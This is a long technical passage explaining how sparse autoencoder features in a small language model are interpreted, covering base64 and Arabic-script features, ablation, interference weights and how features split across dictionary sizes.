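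For a broader check, the team had Anthropic's language model Claude explain features and neurons from examples of where they were active. Claude then used each explanation to judge whether the feature or neuron should promote a given token. Half the tokens came from its top logit weights and half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons.

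Logit weights can still overstate a feature's influence. The weights may be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, or the feature may be active only where other parts of the model have made the tokens it promotes extremely unlikely. The fixed factors in L may also be a poor approximation, since the real rescaling depends on everything else in the vector. Running the model on real text tests whether the feature actually affects the predictions.

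### Ablation and pinning

To ablate a feature, Bricken and colleagues ran a passage through the model up to the MLP layer and used the SAE to compute the feature's activation f at every token. They then replaced the MLP activations x with x − f d, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the change in the log-probability of each token in the passage. They subtracted one feature from the real activations rather than substituting the SAE's reconstruction, so the SAE's reconstruction error did not affect the comparison. A feature that is active on one token changes the prediction of the next, so its effect appears one token after its activation.

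In one short passage, the Arabic feature was active on every token. Removing it made all the tokens in Arabic script less likely and the full stop more likely. The effects were smaller but followed the same pattern in passages where the feature was about half as active. The only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. This is expected because probabilities sum to one, so a feature that makes Arabic characters more likely has to make something else less likely.

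Ablation also helps with the doubtful case of 5'-TCT, where the DNA feature is active on the punctuation. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed, so this early activation is not a false alarm.

A small ablation effect is harder to interpret. If one of the Arabic features in A/1 is removed, the others may still raise the probability of many of the same tokens. Ablating the whole group at once would show whether the features have little effect on the model's predictions even together, or whether their effects just overlap.

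Pinning does the opposite by forcing a feature to be active where it normally would not be. Bricken and colleagues started with the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", which even a very weak model continues predictably. When they fixed the Arabic feature at the highest value they had observed, the model generated text in Arabic script.

This result is partly expected, because the feature's effect on the logits is almost linear, so a large enough activation will favour the tokens with the highest logit weights. Pinning does confirm that the effect survives the model's real normalisation step and can override a strong competing prediction, but it also puts the feature in a situation that may never arise in real text. Ablation is better evidence that the model relies on a feature, because it measures what the feature contributes where it is naturally active.

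### Interference

Most of a feature's logit weights are close to zero, but few are exactly zero, and many of these small weights seem to serve no purpose. Bricken and colleagues noticed this when they compared the Arabic feature with its counterpart in the second model. The two features' activations have a correlation of 0.91, but their logit weights have a correlation of only 0.23. Both features have high weights for Arabic tokens, but their weights for other tokens look like unrelated noise.

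A/1/3949, a feature for citations, is a more extreme example. It is active mainly on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as @pone.0082392, and it predicts the full stop that comes next. Its activations correlate at 0.98 with those of a feature in the second model, but the two features' logit weights correlate negatively. The full stop is the only token with a high weight in both.

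The likely cause is superposition. The model must pass information about its whole vocabulary through a vector of 128 entries, so the directions for different tokens overlap, and raising the prediction for one token also shifts others a little. Researchers call these side effects interference weights. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reproduced the pattern in a network that had to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions. When they trained the network twice from different starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

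Ignoring small weights works fairly well against interference for the Arabic feature, whose useful weights stand apart from the interference weights. Olah and colleagues point out that this fails for the base64 feature, where the two kinds of weights overlap. A modest weight on fr could be a sensible correction or a side effect, and we can't tell which from its size alone.

Large weights can also be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) examines a one-layer model without normalisation, so the approximation L is not needed. Anthropic researchers measured how much individual weights changed the model's output and whether removing them raised or lowered the loss. The largest direct weight for the token IN favours "utions" as the next token. That continuation never occurs in the training data, so any effect the weight has makes the predictions worse.

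The model's features gave mixed results. One feature for Chinese has its largest weights on the Chinese full stop and on bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights improve the model's predictions. Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights are on tokens in Arabic script, so naming it from those tokens would mislabel it as an Arabic feature. Those weights have little effect on the predictions and make them slightly worse.

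Most weights of this kind have very little effect on the model's predictions. The researchers rewrote the model as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by 0.01 nats (the unit of the loss), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1.

Bricken and colleagues reduced the problem with a method that takes little compute. At each token, they multiplied the feature's activation by its logit weight for the token that actually came next, so weights on tokens that never follow the feature don't affect the result. By this measure, features with similar activations in the two models also had similar effects.

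### Comparison with single neurons

If one neuron already did the same job as the base64 feature, the SAE would have added little. This is a real possibility, since a base64 neuron had earlier been found in a SoLU model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, designed SoLU so that the most active neurons suppress the rest. For example, SoLU turns the values (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). This makes a feature more likely to get its own neuron.

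The base64 neuron raised the logits of mixed-case tokens that rarely occur in words and lowered those of common English words. Elhage and colleagues summarised this as a rule that base64 is likely to be followed by more base64. However, they had judged their neurons by the strongest activations, a method they later became more pessimistic about. They also found evidence that SoLU makes some features easier to see while hiding others.

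The ordinary model that Bricken and colleagues studied has no such neuron. The neuron whose activations best match the base64 feature, A/neurons/470, correlates with it at only 0.18. It responds to base64, but also to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. It makes base64 tokens somewhat more likely, but raises the likelihood of other tokens much more, such as the endings of file names.

The Arabic feature's direction also involves many neurons. Every direction has length one, so a feature that matched a single neuron exactly would have one coefficient of 1 and 511 zeros. A direction spread evenly over all 512 neurons would have coefficients of about 0.044. The Arabic feature has 27 coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1, and the three largest are negative, so the feature lowers the activity of those neurons. The neuron that best matches the Arabic feature is also the best match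 for the Hebrew feature, though its correlation with the Hebrew feature is only 0.1.

Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, replicated the main results on another one-layer model, and Bricken and colleagues published his comments with their study. In his dictionary, about 4% of the feature directions were each explained well by a single neuron, and another 4% by two to ten neurons. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons.

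Neurons look more useful in later work than in these figures. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small parts of a model that can perform a task almost by themselves. They mainly studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers, chooses between singular and plural verbs. They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the choice, kept the top ones, set the others to their average values and measured how much of the behaviour remained.

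Arora and colleagues built circuits from individual MLP neurons, and about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly. Earlier comparisons with SAE features had used the output of the MLP layer, after W_down has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating influence made them about as small as circuits built from SAE features. On a separate set of 50 questions about state capitals, changing one neuron's activation made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases.

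Arora and colleagues' result weakens a common argument for SAEs, that neurons are the wrong units for explaining what the model does because no single neuron matches a feature. A few dozen neurons together might explain the model's base64 predictions as well as the SAE feature does, though Arora and colleagues did not test base64. Their result does not show that any single neuron matches the base64 feature, since a neuron can be essential for choosing verbs in a few sentence templates and still respond to unrelated things in other text.

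To compare a base64 feature with individual neurons, researchers can rank the neurons by their influence on base64 predictions, ablate the top few dozen, and separately ablate the feature. They should measure how much each ablation harms the model's predictions on both base64 and ordinary text. If ablating the neurons also harms predictions of code and file names while ablating the feature does not, the feature is the more precise unit.

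### Features that reactivate themselves

Each token a language model generates becomes part of its next input, so a feature can affect its own later activity. The single base64 feature in the smallest dictionary, A/0, raises the probability of tokens such as Qg and zA. If the model generates one of these, that token activates the feature again, which again raises the probability of base64 tokens.

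Bricken and colleagues compare such loops to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. The base64 loop has one state. Names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE involve two. One feature is active on the words and predicts underscores, and another is active on underscores and predicts more capitals. For Tamil letters that take two tokens, one feature is active on the first token and predicts the second, and another does the reverse. A system of four features can produce simple HTML such as `<div>` followed by a new line, some tabs and `<span>`.

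The features in these loops are connected only through the text, unlike those in a circuit in the usual sense. The model learned to predict the next token in existing documents, where base64 usually follows base64, and the loop appears once the model reads its own output. Bricken and colleagues therefore stress that the model did not learn the loops as systems. The simple version also depends on the dictionary being small. In the larger A/1 dictionary, three features cover base64, including one for digits that raises the probability of much the same tokens as the other two, except digits.

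### Deeper models

In the one-layer model, logit weights describe nearly all of a feature's effect because there are no later layers. In a deeper model, later layers also take the feature as input. They can amplify its effect, cancel it or use it for something else, such as computing which earlier tokens to attend to. Logit weights then describe only the feature's direct effect on the output, which may be a small part of what it does.

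In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) examined how far a feature's weights can reveal its role. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B. They multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the model's unembedding, as with logit weights, to find the tokens whose logits it raises most. They also compared the feature's encoder direction with the vectors for input tokens to find which would activate it, and measured how the feature would affect attention in the next layer.

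A feature counted as semantic if its ten top tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. Each cutoff was the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Averaged over all layers, 24% of features in the smaller Gemma model and 26% in the larger one passed all three tests on the output side. These shares ranged from about 50% with the loosest cutoffs to 10% with the strictest.

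The pattern across layers was much more stable. In Gemma, the share of semantic features was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. In Llama, almost no early features favoured a coherent set of output tokens, but more than half did in the last layer. Many early Llama features instead matched a coherent set of input tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the model. Liu and Deng attribute the difference between the models to Gemma using the same vectors for input and output tokens, while Llama uses separate ones. A meaningless list of top output tokens is therefore normal for an early Llama feature and is weak evidence of whether the feature is useful.

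To check these readings, they ablated up to 100 semantic features in each of 16 layers across the larger Gemma model and Llama. They compared each with a non-semantic feature that was active on the same token and had a direction of nearly the same length. Removing the semantic feature had the larger effect on its top token in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change in that token's logit was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison features.

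Part of this gap follows from the design. Liu and Deng chose the token to suit the semantic feature and used the passage on which that feature was most active, so removing it probably took away more. They matched the lengths of the directions but not the activations. Measuring change over the whole vocabulary avoids the problem with the choice of token, but not the problem with the choice of passage. The semantic features also had much larger effects on this measure.

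Their definition would also exclude many encoding-context features. Lists such as "http", "HTTP" and "https" score well on the spelling test. A base64 feature promotes tokens such as zf, mF and Gp, which would score zero for similarity because no two have the same character in the same position, as would AGT and GCC. The figure of about a quarter therefore estimates how many features promote variants of one word, and many of the rest may still have a sensible effect on the output.

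Some of the remaining features work through attention. An attention layer compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token to determine where to take information from. In the larger Gemma model, 54% of features had weights implying a query that would put at least 95% of its attention on ten other features, compared with 10% in Llama. Ablating such features typically changed the attention pattern about 100 times as much as ablating comparison features. A base64 feature in a middle layer could work this way, helping the model find earlier parts of a string without favouring any particular next token. Its logit weights would look like noise, but ablating it would still make the model worse at predicting the string.

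## Following one base64 feature into larger dictionaries

The features in a dictionary depend on its size. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found one feature specific to base64 in A/0 (512 features), three in A/1 (4,096 features) and many more in A/2 (16,384 features). They call this pattern, in which a larger dictionary has several narrower features in place of a smaller dictionary's one broad feature, feature splitting.

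The team trained separate dictionaries on the same model with the same sparsity penalty, so the features in A/1 did not literally split off from those in A/0. The model also processes base64 in the same way whichever dictionary researchers use to describe it. Researchers match features across the dictionaries afterwards and label them "parent" and "child".

The parent is A/0/45, which seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. Even this small dictionary has separate features for hexadecimal (A/0/119) and for text in capitals (A/0/317), so A/0/45 isn't a catch-all for strange-looking text. In A/1, three features together seem to cover everything that A/0/45 covers: A/1/2357 (the base64 feature discussed in the previous sections), A/1/2364 and A/1/1544. All three predict plausible base64 tokens such as zf, mF and Gp. Having three features for one format looked like a fault in the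 method, and Bricken and colleagues discuss them among features that "seemed like bugs".

### Letters and digits

A/1/2357 is active mostly on letters in base64, and A/1/2364 mostly on digits. Their logit weights favour largely the same tokens, except that the digit feature has much lower weights for digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which would have merged [8][9] into [89], so a lone digit is never followed by another.

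Ten of the 64 base64 characters are digits, so a digit should come next about 16% of the time in random data. Ruling digits out lets the model multiply the probability of each remaining character by 64/54, or about 1.19. As a rough estimate that ignores any other effects of the tokenizer, this would lower the loss after each lone digit by ln(64/54), or about 0.17 nats. The gain is modest but available in almost every long base64 string.

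A/0/45 has only one direction, so it favours the same tokens after a digit as after a letter. The larger dictionary has a separate feature for each case. A/1/2364 is a token-in-context feature for the digits, while A/1/2357 is an encoding-context feature that leaves them out. Ablating A/1/2357 alone would leave the predictions that follow single digits largely intact.

### Base64 that encodes text

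Bricken and colleagues saw no obvious rule for when the third feature, A/1/1544, was active. Their first clue was that it responded strongly to one long token, ICAgICAg. A reader can decode this token by hand, four characters at a time, using only the base64 alphabet that Josefsson sets out.

| Character | I | C | A | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 8 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| Six bits | 001000 | 000010 | 000000 | 100000 |

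Joining these bits and splitting them into groups of eight gives 00100000 00100000 00100000. Each byte has the value 32, the ASCII code for a space. ICAg therefore encodes three spaces, and ICAgICAg encodes six.

Programmers indent code with runs of spaces, which may be why such a long piece of base64 was common enough to get its own token. A piece of text can usually take three forms in base64, depending on its alignment, but a long run of spaces always produces ICAg because every alignment leaves groups of three that contain only spaces.

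The clue suggested that A/1/1544 responds to base64 that encodes ASCII text, rather than images, compressed files or other data. To check, the team tried to decode the top examples of all three features. The examples for A/1/1544 contained stretches that decoded to ASCII text, but none of those for A/1/2357 or A/1/2364 did.

Decoding takes some care because an example may begin in the middle of a group of four characters. "The cat" in base64 is VGhlIGNhdA==, and the first four characters, VGhl, decode to "The". Starting one character late gives GhlI, which decodes to two unprintable control characters and an H. Bricken and colleagues therefore selected the stretch of each example that decoded to the most printable characters.

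Picking the best stretch makes it easier to find text by chance. Of the 256 possible bytes, 95 are printable ASCII characters, so three random bytes are all printable about 5% of the time. A long example has many places to start, so a few readable letters in a row would be weak evidence. Twelve random bytes are all printable only about once in 150,000 tries, so a longer readable stretch is much stronger evidence. The other two features are also a control, because the same search found no text in their examples.

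The check covers only top examples, which have the weaknesses described earlier. It doesn't show how often A/1/1544 is active on other kinds of base64, or how much encoded text the feature misses. It also leaves open a narrower explanation, that the feature responds mainly to encoded indentation. One test would be to encode ordinary English sentences with no runs of spaces and see whether the feature activates. Even if it does, it may be responding to statistical patterns that the text leaves in the base64, without the model decoding anything.

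The three features describe overlapping parts of base64. Letters and digits are kinds of token, while encoded text is a kind of string, so a letter token in a string that encodes English fits the descriptions of both A/1/2357 and A/1/1544. Adding up the three features' active tokens could therefore count some base64 tokens twice.

Bricken and colleagues found the distinction between kinds of base64 without looking for it, and they contrast this with methods that search a model for categories researchers already have in mind. A search with a labelled set of base64 strings would probably have found only one category.

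### Companion features in other formats

A/1 also contains related features that respond to some of the tokens the Arabic and Hebrew features miss. A/1/3134 is active on the five instances of ال ("al-") that the main Arabic feature misses, and A/1/3399 is active on the first token of letters that the tokenizer splits in two. A/1/1466 also responds to Arabic and related scripts.

A/1/1016 is active on `\xd7`, the first byte of a Hebrew letter, and predicts the bytes that can complete the letter. As with digits in base64, the features are split by what can come next. After `\xd7`, UTF-8 allows only 64 values for the next byte, and Hebrew letters use 27 of them. After a complete letter, the text can continue with another letter, a space or a punctuation mark.

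This division already appears in the smallest dictionary for some scripts, including Tamil. One of the dictionary's Chinese features is active both on characters that have their own token and on the final parts of characters split across tokens. These tokens look different, but either can be followed by a new whole character or by the first part of a split one. Another Chinese feature is active only on first parts and predicts the parts that complete them.

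This may explain why A/0 separates the parts of a character but not the letters and digits of base64. The first byte of a character rules out nearly everything that could follow a complete character, while a base64 digit leaves about five-sixths of the usual continuations. A dictionary with few features therefore benefits more from separating the parts of a character.

DNA still has only one feature in A/1, A/1/2937. This difference from base64 is hard to explain by tokenization alone. Merges also restrict what can follow a DNA token, but these restrictions involve many particular pairs of letters rather than a broad class like digits. The DNA feature could still split in a larger dictionary, as the single base64 feature did between A/0 and A/1.

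Bricken and colleagues trace a parent feature and its children in detail only for base64. For Arabic, the evidence for a similar history is that more features appear as the dictionary grows and their directions lie close together. The team used UMAP, a method that tries to keep near neighbours together, to place the directions from A/0, A/1 and A/2 on one two-dimensional map. The base64 features formed one cluster and the Arabic features another. Such maps distort distances, so they are better for finding possible matches than for proving them.

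### The same pattern in ordinary prose and in neurons

Features unrelated to encodings also split. A/0/341, the feature for "the" in mathematical prose, predicts general words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". Larger dictionaries have versions for particular subjects. In A/2, one for machine learning (A/2/15021) predicts "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra and topology (A/2/4878) predicts "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory (A/2/2609) predicts "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". The larger dictionaries also have separate features for "the" and "a", which precede slightly different sets of nouns.

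The finer features therefore differ in their effects on the next token as well as in the passages where they are active.

Anthropic researchers had seen something similar in neurons before they used SAEs. Elhage and colleagues noticed that a neuron in a small SoLU model sometimes seemed to split into several in a larger one. A neuron for hexadecimal seemed to split into neurons for particular characters, such as "3" in hexadecimal. Another neuron responded to tokens in German text that also occur in English, and larger models had neurons for individual tokens of this kind, such as the German word "die".

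Here the language model itself grew, so the larger model may have made finer distinctions, whereas A/0 and A/1 are different dictionaries for the same model. Elhage and colleagues also say they had not investigated the pattern in detail. It does suggest that broad categories can split into specific tokens without an SAE, although SoLU, too, encourages only a few neurons to be strongly active at once.

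### Tracing a split

Finding a feature's children requires matching features across dictionaries. The method that takes the least compute is to compare their decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two directions when both have length one. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For random directions in the one-layer model's 512-neuron space, it would typically be within about 0.04 of zero, so even 0.4 is far above what chance would typically produce.

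Related features tend to have similar directions because they have similar effects. Letters and digits in base64 lead to nearly the same predictions, so both require similar neuron activity. Encoder weights are less suitable for matching features because they must also distinguish similar ones, such as the three base64 features. In Neel Nanda's replication, the median cosine similarity between a feature's own encoder and decoder weights was only 0.5.

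The second method compares activations on the same text. Bricken and colleagues used a masked cosine similarity to map the mathematics and physics features. For each pair, they calculated the cosine similarity of the activations on only the tokens where the first feature was active, then on only the tokens where the second was active, and kept the higher value. They linked pairs whose value was above about 0.4.

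Masking helps match a broad feature with a narrow one. Suppose a base64 feature has an activation of 1 on 100 tokens, and a digit feature has an activation of 1 on ten of them. Over all the text, their cosine similarity is 10/√(100 × 10), or about 0.32, which is below the threshold. On the ten digit tokens alone, it is 1, which shows that the base64 feature is active wherever the digit feature is.

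The measure can also match features by accident if they are almost never active, because any two active features have a similarity of 1 on a single token. The team left out the very rare features for this reason or a similar one. The threshold is also quite low. If two features are equally strong wherever they overlap, the similarity on one feature's tokens is the square root of the share on which the other is also active, so an overlap of 16% is enough to reach 0.4. Bricken and colleagues chose this value only to keep the map small enough to read while still showing the variety of splits.

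The choice between decoder similarity and activation similarity may matter less for close matches. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared the two measures on dictionaries for GPT-2 Small in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Among pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5, decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity. Calculating both is safer for weaker matches.

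Both methods miss some families. A/0 has features that seem to be active on every instance of one token, such as " P" at the start of a word the tokenizer has split. Larger dictionaries have many features for " P" in different contexts, which Bricken and colleagues found by reading examples rather than by cosine similarity. A search for children should therefore also include a simple text search, such as listing every A/2 feature that is active on a set of known base64 strings.

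Similarity alone does not establish that a broad feature has split. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) warn that both shared activity and similar directions can suggest parent–child links that are not real. They set stricter conditions for features within one dictionary. The proposed parents must all be active on most of the child's tokens, and their combined contribution must resemble the child's. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve. A feature for web addresses could be active on many base64 tokens, since addresses often contain base64, but its contribution might not resemble that of the base64 feature.

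For base64, a sensible next step is to measure the share of A/0/45's active tokens on which at least one proposed child is also active. A low share would mean that a child is missing. The logit weights then show whether the children raise the probability of different tokens, which is how the digit feature's role became clear. Each child also needs its own tests of specificity and sensitivity, because its similarity to the other children is weak evidence of what it responds to.

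### Links that do not form a tree

Bricken and colleagues found that mathematics and physics features both split and merge from one dictionary to the next, so a feature can have more than one parent, although the word "splitting" suggests only one. For instance, a feature for "the" in physics could reasonably be linked to both a general feature for "the" and a feature for physics.

Their low threshold probably added some of these links. But Leask and colleagues used a much stricter threshold for GPT-2, a decoder similarity of 0.7, and still found features in larger dictionaries that matched several in a smaller one. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with at most two mutually perpendicular directions, because the squares of its similarities to them cannot add up to more than 1. At 0.4, the limit is six. Shen and colleagues therefore let each feature have any number of parents,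 including none, and compare whole sets of parents instead of adding links one by one.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes. In some hierarchies, a broad parent feature became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then easier again at larger sizes.

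This may or may not apply to token-by-token activations in a one-layer model, but it is a reason to compare more than two dictionary sizes. If A/2 has no general base64 feature, A/5 could still have one. A general feature that persists may fail to activate on some inputs where narrower features activate instead, a failure known as feature absorption.

### Moving features between dictionaries

A larger dictionary contains finer versions of a smaller one's features, but it may also contain features the smaller one missed. Comparing feature directions helps tell these apart, but it doesn't show whether a feature adds information. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask tested this by moving features from one dictionary into another, and Leask and colleagues developed the method further.

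The basic step is to add one feature from the larger dictionary to the smaller dictionary's reconstruction and measure the change in squared error. Suppose the activations have strength 4 along the feature's direction. If the smaller dictionary misses this direction completely, the error along it is 16, and adding the feature with an activation of 4 reduces the error to zero. If the smaller dictionary already reconstructs the direction with strength 3.5, the error is only 0.25. Adding the feature then counts the same information twice, which brings the total strength to 7.5 and raises the error to 12.25.

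Bussmann and Leask mainly used GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries for the input to one of its middle layers. They added each of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, by itself, to a smaller dictionary of 768. They also recorded each added feature's highest decoder similarity to any feature in the smaller dictionary.

| Highest similarity | Features that lowered the error | Features that raised the error |
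|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Nearly all the features without a close match added information. Adding all 657 at once reduced the error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller dictionary has a similarity of only 0.35 and responds to words such as "suggest" and "note". The smaller dictionary also reconstructed passages with "make sure" unusually badly, which suggests that it had no feature for the phrase.

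A close match is a less reliable sign. About a third of the features above 0.7 still lowered the error, so they may have carried some new information along with the old, or corrected an imperfect reconstruction. Bussmann and Leask describe the threshold as somewhat arbitrary. It also depends on the model. Leask and colleagues found that 0.4 worked better for two dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B.

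Training differences alone cannot explain most of the unmatched features. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94% of features had a match above 0.7, but only 57% of the features in the 1,536-feature dictionary had such a match in the dictionary half its size.

Features in the larger dictionary that overlap with ones in the smaller dictionary have to replace them. The researchers linked every pair with a similarity above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a whole, removing the parents and inserting all their children. Most of these swaps slightly raised the error but reduced the number of features active at once. Adding the new features first and then swapping the others let the researchers move gradually from the smaller dictionary to the larger one.

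In a comment on their post, the researchers described a similar split among features for weekdays. A single weekday feature in the 768-feature dictionary corresponded to features for individual days in a dictionary of 49,152, and its direction was close to the average of theirs. Some intermediate features covered several days. This suggests also checking whether the base64 feature A/0/45 points roughly towards the average of its three children, weighted by how often and how strongly each is active.

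The stitching experiments did not include the one-layer model, and Bussmann and Leask had not tried the method on MLP activations, which A/0 and A/1 describe. Stitching would still be a good test of the third base64 feature, A/1/1544. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a split can improve a dictionary's training score without recovering anything more from the model, so the existence of A/1/1544 does not show whether A/0 had missed the difference between encoded text and other data.

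Adding A/1/1544 to A/0 could raise the error even if part of the feature were new, because its direction overlaps with that of A/0/45 and the shared part would be counted twice. A fairer test would replace A/0/45 with all three children and measure the error separately on base64 that encodes text and base64 that encodes random bytes. Repeating the swap without A/1/1544 would show how much that feature contributes. If it carries information that A/0 lacks, leaving it out should harm the reconstruction of encoded text much more than that of encoded random bytes.

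## Why larger dictionaries split features, and which size to trust

A/0, A/1 and A/2 describe the same language model, but A/0 has one base64 feature, A/1 has three, and A/2 has many more. The larger dictionaries may be picking up distinctions that the model makes, or the way SAEs learn may be creating them. If the model represents digits in base64 as a separate case, A/0/45 merges several things into one feature. If it doesn't, A/0/45 may be the better description, and the split in A/1 comes from how SAEs learn.

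### Many fine features in the model

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, which an SAE would find if its dictionary had no size limit. Many of these features come in groups with similar effects on the next token, and the model represents the members of a group with similar directions. A dictionary too small for the whole set has one feature per group. On this view, A/0/45 summarises the base64 group, while the base64 features in A/1 and A/2 describe it in more detail.

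If the conjecture is right, each new base64 feature should have its own effect on the next token, and splitting should stop once the dictionary has a feature for every member of the group. Dictionary size would also matter less, since a dictionary of any size would give a usable picture at some level of detail. Bricken and colleagues found this encouraging for large models, where a complete dictionary might be infeasible. They also allowed that there may be no correct number of features.

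The digit feature, A/1/2364, has its own effect, because it gives digits much lower weights than the other two base64 features do. But an SAE could also produce such a feature by combining two simpler ones.

### How the sparsity penalty creates combinations

Suppose the model represents base64 with a unit vector b and single digits with a unit vector d, at right angles to b. A letter in base64 produces b, a digit in ordinary prose produces d, and a digit in base64 produces b + d. A dictionary with one feature for each direction reconstructs all three perfectly.

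If we add a third feature that points halfway between the two, its direction is (b + d)/√2, so an activation of √2, or about 1.41, reproduces b + d exactly. The table gives the L1 penalty on each token without the constant λ.

| Token | Active with two features | Penalty | Active with the merged feature added | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter in base64 | base64 | 1 | base64 | 1 |
| Digit in prose | digit | 1 | digit | 1 |
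| Digit in base64 | base64 and digit | 2 | merged | 1.41 |

The merged feature gives an equally good reconstruction with a smaller sparsity penalty, so training favours it whenever the dictionary has room. The base64 feature then becomes inactive on digits, as A/1/2357 is, although the language model is unchanged. Merging reduces the penalty more when it combines more directions, since k perpendicular directions have a penalty of k separately and √k together. The reduction is smaller when the directions are similar. For two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8, merging lowers the penalty only from 2 to 1.90.

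Leask and colleagues illustrate the same pressure with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes require six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The nine features are sparser but add no information.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, opens with the base64 split and generalises the argument. Whenever two features with different directions are active on the same input, a single feature pointing at that input gives the same reconstruction for a smaller penalty. If the dictionary can be large enough, the best one has a separate feature for every input that lies in a new direction, so there is no natural size at which splitting stops. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives an example in which a random dictionary of 1,000 features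 gets a better training score than the best possible dictionary of two.

Dorrell also proves that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another one is. Such a dictionary could not contain both a general base64 feature and a feature for encoded text within base64, even if the model had both. The disappearance of A/0/45 from the larger dictionaries is therefore not evidence that the model lacks a general category for base64.

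For a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, the rule held on ordinary web text, with no violations among 14 million pairs of features, but failed on French and German Wikipedia and on source code. In code, one feature was active on indentation in general and another only on nested indentation, although on web text the second responded to islands and beaches. Whether two features look like parent and child can therefore depend on the text, and a dictionary trained on little code may describe code badly.

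These proofs concern the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with known features, some of which occurred only alongside others. None of the SAEs recovered the full set, and none merged features in the way the theory predicts. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with about ten times too many active features, and most of their directions were far from the true ones. The sum in the table therefore shows what the penalty favors, but can't show that A/1/2364 arose that way.

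### When a combination is real

Bricken and colleagues accept that the penalty may push too far towards combinations, but they doubt that this is the whole explanation. Their example is the word "the" in physics texts. If the model had separate features for "the" and for physics, their effects on the next-token scores would add up. Suppose a certain noun should get a boost of 3, but only after "the" in a physics text. If each feature supplies half, the noun also gets a boost of 1.5 after "the" in a recipe and after every other word in the physics text. A single feature for the combination avoids both errors, so training a model to make sharp predictions could favor one.

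The digit feature may not need a combination of this kind, although this is an inference from the published facts, not an experimental result. The tokenizer merges adjacent digits everywhere, so a general rule that lowers the scores of all digits after a lone digit would be correct in prose and code as well as in base64. Adding that rule to a general base64 feature gives the pattern seen in A/1/2364, which favours the usual base64 tokens except digits. Softmax would then redistribute the digits' probability among the remaining tokens.

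The model might not need its MLP layer to follow the rule, because the rule depends only on the current token. So the argument from sharper predictions gives little support to a separate unit for digits in base64, and the sparsity penalty explains the feature at least as well.

A digit in prose also makes spaces, full stops and percent signs more likely. Those predictions would be wrong in base64, so a general digit feature with these effects would need something to cancel them there. The simplest test is to measure how much a lone digit lowers the scores of other digits in base64, prose and code. Similar reductions would suggest a general rule. A researcher could also subtract the average activation vector for letters in base64 from the average for digits in base64, then do the same for variable names. If the two differences match, the model is probably adding a digit direction to whatever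 the context supplies.

The argument works better for A/1/1544, the feature for base64 that encodes text. Adding a general English prose feature to a general base64 feature would raise the scores of English words, which don't belong in the string, and wouldn't specifically raise the score of ICAgICAg, the token that encodes six spaces. A feature for encoded text can therefore make predictions that the sum of the two general features can't. Of the three base64 features, this one is the most likely to reflect a distinction in the model itself.

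### Absorption

Sometimes a broad feature survives in a larger dictionary but fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this failure "feature absorption" and studied it using the first letters of words, because the correct answer is known for every word.

The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and had it complete the same sentence for a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations at the new word, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing. Then they looked for the SAE feature that best matched each probe in published dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. The probes identified first letters better than the features from any of the dictionaries did.

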